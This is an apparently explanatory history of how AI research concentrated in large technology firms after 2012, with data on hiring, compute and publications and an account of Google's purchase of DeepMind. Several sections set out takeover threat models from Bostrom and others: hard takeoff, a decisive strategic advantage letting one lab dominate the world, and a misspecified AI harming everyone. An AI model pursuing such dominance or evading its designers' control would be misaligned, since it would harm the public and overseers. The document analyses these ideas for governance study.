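# Who should control advanced AI: the concentration of AI research in large technology firms in the mid-2010s and the first arguments over it

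## Why control of AI became a question in the mid-2010s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or planning a route. For decades universities did much of the leading work. Between about 2012 and 2018 a few technology companies, Google above all, hired many of the best researchers and gave them computing power and data that universities could not match. Some of the people involved expected the field to eventually produce machines at least as capable as humans at nearly everything. If they were right, it mattered a great deal who owned a handful of research groups, and they began to argue about this in public and in boardrooms.

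### Deep learning and the 2012 result

A technique called deep learning attracted the companies. A deep learning system is a network of simple units arranged in layers and loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights are random at first, so the network's output for a picture of a dog is meaningless. A training program compares the output with the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After many such corrections, the network can label dogs, including dogs that were not in its training pictures, without anyone having written a rule for what a dog looks like.

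Researchers had known the basic method since the 1980s, and many had written it off for hard problems. A result from the University of Toronto changed their minds. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million adjustable weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.3 million examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. On new pictures from the 2010 edition of ImageNet's annual contest, its first guess was wrong 39.7 percent of the time, and its top five guesses missed the right answer 18.9 percent of the time. In the 2012 contest, a variant of the network had a five-guess error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used older methods. The year before, the winning error had fallen by between two and three points.

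Although a photo-sorting contest is weak evidence about intelligence in general, people were impressed by how little of the method was specific to photographs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later said that deep learning was exciting because researchers were looking for general solutions to learning problems that occur across many tasks.

The method also works better at larger scale. Each correction requires arithmetic on all 60 million weights, and the training program shows the network every photograph dozens of times, so more processing power ("compute") allows a bigger network or longer training. The Toronto group used only two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Data matters because a network with that many weights can simply memorise a small set of examples, and a bigger network generally needs more of them. Getting a large network to train at all also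 took considerable skill, which few researchers had in 2012. A company with data centres, billions of users' photographs and a large salary budget could bring together more compute, data and skilled researchers than the Toronto group had.

Publishing research does not remove this advantage. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if all developers have the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between them are in compute and data.

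The speed of progress also surprised experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee had seen its October 2015 games against a weaker professional and expected to win "by a near landslide". He lost the first three games in four days. Bostrom's January 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, listed Lee's statements in order, ending with the third defeat, when he "kind of felt powerless". The match suggests that an expert's confidence could go out of date within months, though it is weak evidence about open-ended work because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

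### The organisations and the people

Four research groups recur in the arguments over control:

- Google Brain, Google's in-house deep learning team, began in 2011.
- DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded in 2010, has belonged to Google since 2014.
- Facebook AI Research, Facebook's laboratory, opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images.
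- OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco and a counterweight to the companies.

So do eight people:

- Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, ran DeepMind.
- Mustafa Suleyman led DeepMind's applied work, including its work in health.
- Larry Page co-founded Google, headed it until 2015, and then headed its parent company, Alphabet, until December 2019.
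- Sundar Pichai succeeded Page at Google in 2015 and at Alphabet in 2019.
- Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, invested early in DeepMind and later co-founded OpenAI.
- Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI, and became its chief executive in 2019.
- Greg Brockman left the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer, to help found OpenAI.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-author of the ImageNet paper, left Google Brain to lead OpenAI's research.

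### Four terms from the debate

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (July 2014). Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it, as Brundage noted in his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), and Bostrom told an interviewer that his ideas were catching on at major technology companies. The book was the common reference, though some people who used its terms may not have read it.

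Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the older idea, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. DeepMind and OpenAI both declared it their goal. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) picture its mature form as cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research, except where customers want a human to do the work, as with handmade goods.

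Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists three forms he thinks it could take: a system that thinks as a person does but much faster, a well-organized group of many lesser minds, or a system capable of kinds of thought that people are not. Digital minds would start with some advantages, since an owner could copy them at will and run them on components about ten million times faster than neurons.

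A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone else to catch up or respond. Bostrom's own word was "fast", and he meant minutes to days. He called a rise over months or years "moderate" and one over decades or centuries "slow". His argument starts from a simple equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimisation power", the effort going into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Human researchers supply the effort at first, but at a point Bostrom called "crossover", the system itself begins to supply most of it.

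Suppose that after crossover the effort is proportional to intelligence, *O = cI*, and that recalcitrance, *R*, stays constant. Then *I* grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, and doubles every *R* ln 2 / *c* units of time. That is a hard takeoff only if the doubling time is very short. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, say in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate rises with the square of *I*, and *I* reaches infinity at a finite date, though in practice some physical limit would stop it first. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on *R*. Bostrom gave reasons why it might be low: a project could buy far more hardware, a machine could quickly read everything on the internet, or a single missing insight could make everything else work. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one remained possible.

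This was among the most disputed arguments in the book. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a later set of notes for the same reading group, went through the argument step by step and did not think it held. One of her doubts was about how near crossover would be. If Google made web search 10 percent faster, she wrote, and its staff spent perhaps 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the company's own work would speed up by about 0.05 percent, which is a very weak feedback loop. She also looked for evidence that more effort brings faster progress, and chose renewable energy as a test before she knew the answer. In that one case, which cannot settle much, funding jumped around 1980 but the performance curves stayed surprisingly straight.

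A reader commenting on Grace's notes raised what looks in hindsight like the best objection, that a human-level machine would probably have read the internet already, since reading it is an obvious way to reach that level. Developers did later train language models on vast amounts of web text well before the models could match people generally. Brundage's review includes two other doubters. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so a single project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, suspected that the complexity that limits humans might also limit machines.

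A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the circumstances, so a technology that could have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

In a comment under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether a company could gain a decisive lead. He pointed out that even if the team under discussion, which had a billion-dollar budget, became ten thousand times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of world output. (Ten trillion dollars is about an eighth of the world economy of 2017.) He thought a small firm could gain such a lead if the value of what it held changed abruptly, so that its share of the world's resources jumped from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Without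 rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could also produce a decisive lead. Still, the fear that one laboratory might come to rule the world is much easier to defend if takeoff is fast.

### Control and politics

Bostrom separated two problems that advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to build a system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good.

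If a company built a superintelligent system that always did what its owner meant and never pursued aims of its own, it would have solved the control problem. The owner could then ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, or for the ruin of every competitor and a file on every journalist, and the system would serve him equally well. Better engineering would not settle the political problem of who should control such a system, and may even make it worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites, which rulers have so far needed.

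An AI could also cause a disaster under a well-meaning owner. If the owner told it to keep humans safe and happy, it might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", in an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong.

People who worry mainly about keeping AI under control will probably prefer a few careful developers with time to get the engineering right, an arrangement that will make those who worry mainly about politics uneasy. Bostrom's book offered a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Brundage thought the principle worthy but was unsure how much progress it represented, since people had long recognised the social stakes of research and had already called for building values into the design and governance of technology. He added that AI already affected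 billions of people every day, so there was a case for governing it more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever came.

### Who builds, who decides, who gains

In *Clopen AI*, an overview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of "concentrating power to create AGI and determine its values". Creating a system is a different power from determining its values, but the debate often confused the two, and confused both with the question of who would profit. It helps to separate three questions: who builds the technology, who decides on its use, and who receives the gains.

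With most technologies the answers differ. A drug company develops a vaccine, a regulator and a health ministry decide who may have it, and the gains go to patients as well as shareholders. An arrangement can also do well on one question and badly on another. A company could share its AI profits generously but give the public no say in what the AI does. Bostrom and colleagues argue that having a say matters even if the payments are large, because most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives. They also argue that fairness requires sharing the gains. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she should get a share of the benefits if it goes well.

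In a hard takeoff, the three questions would become one. If the first developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, it also decides how the AI is used and who receives the proceeds. Anyone who expects this will see ownership of the laboratory as nearly the whole issue. If progress is slower, governments, courts and competitors have time to act, and the developer may be only one of several parties with a say. Who receives the gains would still matter. Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so machines that replace labour could widen inequality even without a hard takeoff.

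### Timeline, 2012 to 2019

- Autumn 2012: The Toronto network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
- March 2013: Google buys DNNresearch, the small company of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever.
- December 2013: Facebook announces its AI laboratory.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI.
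- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launch the Partnership on AI, an industry body.
- January 2017: Researchers and executives meet at Asilomar, California, and draw up principles that include shared benefit.
- July 2017: Britain's data regulator finds that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind patient records.
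- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns and remains under the non-profit's board.

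## How far AI research had gathered in a few firms

The argument over who should control AI started from the factual claim that a few companies, Google above all, already had most of the people, machines and results that mattered. Companies could pull ahead of universities without any one company pulling ahead of the rest, so the two trends need separate evidence. There is strong evidence that companies were overtaking universities in the mid-2010s. The evidence that Google was pulling far ahead of its competitors is patchier, and much of it comes from people at OpenAI who wanted money to catch up.

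### People

The bidding for deep learning researchers began days after the Toronto group published its ImageNet paper. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, describes how Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese search company Baidu, put Hinton in touch with a Baidu vice president, who offered $12 million to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could hear other offers first, and Baidu agreed. The three reckoned that companies would pay far more for a start-up than for a few new employees, so they created DNNresearch, which had no product and no plans to make one.

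Hinton ran the auction by email from a casino hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012, during NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large annual AI conference. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part, and Hinton did not tell them who the other bidders were. After each bid, the rest had an hour to raise the price by at least a million dollars. DeepMind, then two years old, could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, nearly $15 million per person. Hinton then stopped the auction and sold to Google.

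He could probably have got more. Google's negotiators thought he was joking when he said he was stopping. But he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about the price, and he later admitted he had wanted Google all along. A bad back also kept him from travelling to China. So the auction is good evidence of what companies would pay for academics, but it does little to show that Google could outbid its competitors.

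Those competitors were hiring too. LeCun had moved to Facebook, and in a blog post from the month Google bought DeepMind, Braun (2014) noted that Amazon had set up a laboratory under Ralf Herbrich, formerly of Microsoft Research and Facebook, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore.

One of the clearest cases of damage to a university involved Uber, which was never a leading AI laboratory. In February 2015 Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University. It then hired four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians from the university's robotics engineering centre. The centre employed more than 100 people, according to the Tribune-Review. Fortune (2015) reported that some of the offers were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

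Some of the scientists who left had been leading funded projects, and the centre's funding fell. Its projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year. Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) put the projected figure for the following year at $14 million, with a partial recovery to $17 million expected after that. The partners had yet to start a joint project. Uber gave the university $5.5 million for robotics faculty and graduate research, the university won four new federal projects worth over $11 million, and the dean of computer science said he was very happy with the outcome. The dean's satisfaction is weak evidence, but a famous department can clearly rebuild, which a weaker one might not have managed.

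*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites a count by Gofman and Jin of 180 professors whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, an average of only about 12 a year. A count of professors omits people who joined a company straight from their doctorate, as Krizhevsky and Sutskever did. It can also suggest that the professors left their universities entirely, but LeCun, for example, kept his post at New York University while he worked for Facebook.

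Pay helps to explain the departures. In February 2016 Greg Brockman emailed Musk and Altman a list of what competitors were offering. The email became public years later and appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Facebook was paying one engineer, Andrew Tulloch, $800,000 a year, much of it in shares, and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman ranked among the best scientists in the field, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Apple, which Brockman thought "a bit desperate", was offering $550,000 in cash.

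DeepMind made the lowest offer on the list, $250,000 in total, which was less than the $275,000 salary OpenAI was paying its founding staff.

These figures come from a recruiter's notes about a few unusually sought-after people, and there was no letter for the $1.25 million Facebook offer. But Brockman was using the figures to decide what to pay, so he had a reason to get them right. If they are roughly correct, several companies, including Google, were paying sums that few universities could match, and Google wasn't paying the most.

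### Computing power

At the time of Brockman's email, Sutskever thought the field needed key ideas more than hardware. He told Musk that top people produce those ideas and that massive clusters of machines were worth having but less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and his reasons are the best explanation from the period of why universities fell behind.

A laboratory can use a large stock of GPUs to run many experiments side by side, or to run one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, owning more GPUs had not made a big experiment run faster. GPUs that train one network together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, and the time they spent waiting for each other cancelled the benefit of adding more. So Google could run more experiments than a university, but each one was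 about the same size.

The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a laboratory will wait *T* days for a result and can put *N* GPUs to work on one experiment with efficiency *e*, where *e* = 1 means that no GPU wastes any time. The largest experiment it can run, measured in GPU-days, is

$$C_{\max} = N \times T \times e$$

In an email of July 2017, Sutskever put the longest practical experiment at seven to ten days, because researchers who wait longer lose track of what they were trying to find out. The size of an experiment then depended on how many GPUs could work together and how efficiently. When only a few could usefully do so, no laboratory, however rich, could run an experiment larger than a few dozen GPU-days. In 2017, Facebook published a way to train a large image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Ten days on 256 GPUs is 2,560 GPU-days, which would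 take a single GPU seven years. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

He did not explain how he arrived at the 95 percent figure, and he was asking for ten times as many GPUs within two months. In July he also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so his confidence is weak evidence. But the mechanism is sound, and it explains how academics could quickly become uncompetitive without getting any worse at research.

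In the July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, so on those figures Brain had about 167 times as many and Facebook 25 to 33 times as many. DeepMind had rented 5,000 of Brain's GPUs for AlphaGo alone, more than eight times OpenAI's total. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to reach 5,000 as soon as possible, which would still have left Brain with 20 times as many.

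These figures are a rival's guesses, in a message that went on to ask for large amounts of capital. They are also slightly inconsistent. Sutskever wrote that Brain had "an order of magnitude or two" more GPUs than anyone else, or 10 to 100 times as many, but by his own figures it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. He had worked at Brain until late 2015 and presumably knew something about its hardware, though what he knew would have been getting out of date. I would trust the ranking but not the exact ratios.

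Cost may explain why a company could get so far ahead. Sutskever's upper estimate for the 4,400 extra GPUs he wanted was $12 million, or about $2,700 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost around $270 million, a little over 1 percent of Alphabet's reported 2016 profit of roughly $20 billion. For a university, a single project could strain the budget. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, and compare it with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute.

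Later data fits the idea of a sudden change. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable machine-learning models, meaning those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their date, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Since 2017, the year of Sutskever's emails, teams made up entirely of industry researchers have dominated.

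Besiroglu and colleagues also examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and compared the hardware that research teams reported using. Teams with industry members had machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams. Around 30 percent of the teams with industry members had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, while the rest had equipment within the academic range.

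A ranking by compute favours researchers who run compute-heavy experiments, and academics study many questions that don't need them. The fall from 65 to 10 percent therefore measures who builds large systems, not who does good research. Large systems are probably the right thing to count in an argument about who might build AGI, at least if compute matters as much as Sutskever came to think.

Data is harder to compare. Ahmed and Wahed argue, plausibly, that Google, Facebook and Amazon benefited from large private datasets, but they do not measure those datasets. The ImageNet photographs used for the 2012 result were public.

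### Published research

Ahmed and Wahed made the most careful study of who produced the research. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. They treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment, which transformed ten AI conferences and, they assumed, had little effect on the other 47.

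A simple comparison of the two sets would be misleading if they were already on different paths. Ahmed and Wahed instead used the 47 other conferences, together with each AI conference's own record before 2012, to estimate how many papers a group would have published there if deep learning had not taken off. The effect is the average gap between the real number and the estimate:

$$\text{effect} = \text{average of }\left[\,Y_{it}(1) - \hat{Y}_{it}(0)\,\right]$$

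Here *Y*(1) is the number of papers the group published at AI conference *i* in year *t*, and *Ŷ*(0) is the estimated number without the breakthrough. The model also accounts for the size of each conference, so that growth in the field is not counted as growth in a company's share. The results were as follows.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 |
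| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| All firms except the ten largest technology firms | +19.9 |
| Large firms outside technology | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The effect for large technology firms was small until about 2014, then grew to around 180 papers per conference in 2019. It disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed reran the analysis on two software engineering conferences, and also when they assumed, as a test, that the deep learning breakthrough had come in 2009. Both results are what we would expect if deep learning was responsible for the effect.

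More than half of the firms' gain was concentrated in the ten largest technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Tencent. The other firms also made a sizeable gain, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute partly to Baidu, Nvidia, Uber and the Chinese company SenseTime.

The top 50 universities gained almost as much as the companies did, often on the same papers. A paper counts towards a group if at least one of its authors works there, so a joint paper by Google and Stanford counts for both. Papers written by firms alone rose by only 8 per conference, while papers that firms wrote with universities rose by 41. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the gains shrank to 22 papers for large technology firms and 18 for elite universities, and universities ranked 51–200 also showed a loss. Companies and elite universities seem to have pulled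 ahead of everyone else together, rather than companies pushing academia out.

It is less certain that compute caused the split. Ahmed and Wahed tested this using one estimate per year of the compute that the best-known models needed. With only yearly figures, they could not separate the effect of compute from the effects of salaries and publicity, which were rising over the same period. Their analysis of abstracts from one leading conference gives some support to the compute explanation, because large firms wrote more about deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. They also concede that their estimates of the later effects for firms may be too high, because a company that moves its researchers into AI publishes less in other areas, which lowers the baseline.

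A count of papers gives an ignored paper the same weight as a famous one. Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which studied the most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19, describes the makers of AI systems as predominantly big technology companies and elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed found the same groups pulling ahead. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since famous laboratories attract them partly because of their fame.

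A much cruder figure made the greatest impression on Musk. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a deep learning conference, including those it had rejected. Google had 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy warned that the measure was imperfect, since some companies care less about publishing, and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

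Later that day Karpathy told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research". The ICLR count does not support this. The four universities together had 80 to 120 submissions, about as many as Google or more. If Google's 83 had been a third of the total, there would have been 249 submissions, leaving at most 86 for all other universities and companies. This ignores joint papers, which would change the figures slightly. Google submitted considerably more papers than any other single institution, but its share must have been much smaller than a third.

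In his reply, Brockman named two major demonstrations of working systems from the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. He also listed eight advances that practitioners admired. DeepMind had made two, and Google, Facebook and Nvidia one each. Graduate students had made the other three, and by 2018 all three students were working at Google or OpenAI. Brockman was making a case for his own laboratory, and someone else would have drawn up a different list. If his is roughly fair, universities were still producing some of the best ideas but were not keeping the people who had them.

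### Open work and strong rivals

One could reasonably argue that this concentration mattered little, because the companies gave so much away. Their researchers published papers that anyone could read. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, the software its own teams used to build neural networks. A programmer describes the network, and TensorFlow works out how to correct each weight and spreads the arithmetic over the available processors. This had taken considerable skill, but now a student could do it on a laptop for free. Facebook later released a similar tool, PyTorch.

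Google went further in 2018 by releasing BERT, a language model it had already trained, so that researchers could start from a model they could not have afforded to build. Besiroglu and colleagues found that 65 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, about 3 percent of the total, studied or used models of the BERT family. This suggests that the concentration of research in one company helped people outside it a good deal.

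The companies had their own reasons to give their tools away. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that outsiders find bugs and suggest improvements, new recruits arrive already knowing the company's tools, and a popular release can become the standard that everyone else builds on. A company that also sells cloud computing may gain customers. These motives don't make the tools less useful to a student, but they mean that a company will tend to release what benefits it and may stop when the benefit ends.

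Google gave away TensorFlow but not the use of its data centres. Karpathy thought open research could even strengthen Google, because the company could copy any published advance and run it at a scale others could not afford. Ahmed and Wahed cite evidence that AI papers from industry were harder to reproduce than academic ones, so publishing a result did not always give outsiders what they needed to check it.

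A better objection to the idea that Google had already won is that it had strong competitors. Baidu had been willing to pay more than $40 million for three people. Facebook paid some researchers more than Google did, if Brockman was right, and published the method for training on 256 GPUs. Microsoft had 3,302 papers at the top AI conferences between 2000 and 2019. Google had a clear lead on two measures, its stock of GPUs and its submissions to ICLR, but the GPU figures are a competitor's guesses and the ICLR count covers one conference in one year. Pay, the DNNresearch auction, the growth in published papers and Brockman's list of advances all suggest that several companies were strong.

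Google owned both Brain and DeepMind, which Brockman and Sutskever generally counted separately. Counting them together makes Google's position look stronger on nearly every measure, although DeepMind's researchers sometimes had trouble getting access to the hardware. Sutskever had heard that when Brain's staff ran large jobs, they used up DeepMind's allowance.

### The position by 2026

The gap between companies and universities has widened. In 2022, the last year that Besiroglu and colleagues cover, industry-only teams built around 81 percent of large-scale models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion adjustable weights that appeared that year, industry laboratories built 16 on their own, and academic institutions built one. China is a partial exception, because government-supported laboratories there have trained some very large models outside industry. Elsewhere, universities that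 want to study the most advanced systems mostly have to study systems that companies built.

The fear that Google would leave everyone else behind has proved largely wrong. Musk responded to the ICLR count by warning that, without dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Google merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023, and the combined laboratory had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Google remains at the frontier, but so do OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. In 2018 Karpathy had told Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, which he valued at $800 billion, and that he saw no way to raise money on that scale within a decade except through an alliance with Tesla.

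The number of companies at the frontier may understate concentration, because they depend on a small group of suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that counting the makers of models is the wrong way to measure concentration. Nvidia holds a strategic position in specialised chips and the software that runs on them. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon own large clouds, and they and Meta also develop models and control ways of distributing them to users. Models from rival companies may therefore run on the same chips in the same cloud.

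Spending reinforces this, according to Marciniak. Leading models have become more expensive to train, and the companies best placed to pay are those that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better models then bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Marciniak reviews other people's work and does not calculate anyone's share of the world's compute, so his article can't be used to compare the concentration of ownership with that in 2017. He does identify a kind of dependence that a count of papers or models would miss. Even OpenAI, the intended counterweight, became tied to Microsoft through large investments, as Metz notes.

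## Google's purchase of DeepMind and its first safety board

DeepMind's founders wanted a rich company's money and computers, but they didn't want that company to have sole control of AGI if DeepMind managed to build it. In January 2014 they sold DeepMind to Google on terms they hoped would meet both aims.

### Why DeepMind sold

DeepMind started in 2010 with £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. According to Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to a conference that Thiel funded, to get a minute of Thiel's time. About two years later Hassabis met Musk, who planned to settle Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines might follow them there. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, Musk had not thought of this, and he soon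 invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

By the end of 2012, DeepMind was finding it harder to raise money. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Thiel would not invest again because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The auction of Hinton's company had just shown how much large firms would pay for researchers. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues write that he now decided he had no choice but to sell.

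Hodson disagrees. He writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Both accounts could be true, since DeepMind could have had enough cash to keep a small laboratory open but too little to compete with Google for staff and hardware. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, a hundred times what it had first raised, and lost £282 million. Games probably could not have covered that, and Hassabis had already closed one games studio, in 2005. He also disliked the time fundraising took, and according to the LessWrong reviewer he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

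### The bidders and the price

Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Page had seen DeepMind's software learn to play Atari video games, and Musk may have helped interest him by boasting about his own investment. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating.

Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. Metz and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would not accept their conditions. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons could be true, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave some support to the first. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), he said that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google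 promised a neutral board. Tallinn had not taken part in the negotiations, but if he was right, the founders accepted less money partly to secure their conditions, which suggests that they were serious about them.

Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, saying that he wanted to safeguard it for humanity. It is unclear whether he or Google offered the laboratory more autonomy. Without Thiel, he might not have been able to raise enough money, although OpenAI and Anthropic later raised very large sums as independent laboratories.

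Reports of the price vary. Mizroch (2015), in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, put it at about $400 million, Hodson at $600 million, and Metz and colleagues at $650 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, or roughly $660 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the $400 million figure may come from confusing pounds with dollars.

### The conditions

The founders obtained a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology and a board to oversee its safety and ethics. They also kept the laboratory in London, as Hassabis had always insisted. In describing the ban, Metz and colleagues mention only military purposes, while Mizroch adds intelligence work, which would cover at least some surveillance.

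The board's legal basis was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson was the first to report. Senior London barristers drew it up, and both sides signed it the year before the sale. According to Hodson's source, it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Google could not take over the technology on its own.

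A second source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the panel. If so, the arrangement did much more to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect the public from DeepMind. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer his detailed questions about the contract. Outsiders could not check how the contract defined "AGI" or who would decide whether DeepMind had built it.

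Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind was so worried about. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military, but acknowledged that Google might only want a better search engine.

### The case for one careful leader

Hassabis believed that safe AI was most likely if one group led the field. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to concentrate on building a safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis mentioned the idea periodically, and it seems to have been more a hope than a worked-out plan.

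Part of the case for it is that a long lead leaves time for safety work. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a project far ahead of its competitors could afford to be careful, while close competitors would be tempted to skimp. A simple model shows how the number of developers matters. Suppose that *n* equally capable developers would each finish at some random moment in the next *T* years, independently of each other. The average gap between the first to finish and the second is then

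$$\text{average lead} = \frac{T}{n+1}$$

If *T* is 12 years, the average lead is four years with two developers and one year with eleven. A safety problem that takes two years to solve fits within the four-year lead but not the one-year lead. Real developers copy each other, which shortens the lead, and the leader may not know how far ahead it is. The leader also has to spend the time on safety, which the calculation does not guarantee.

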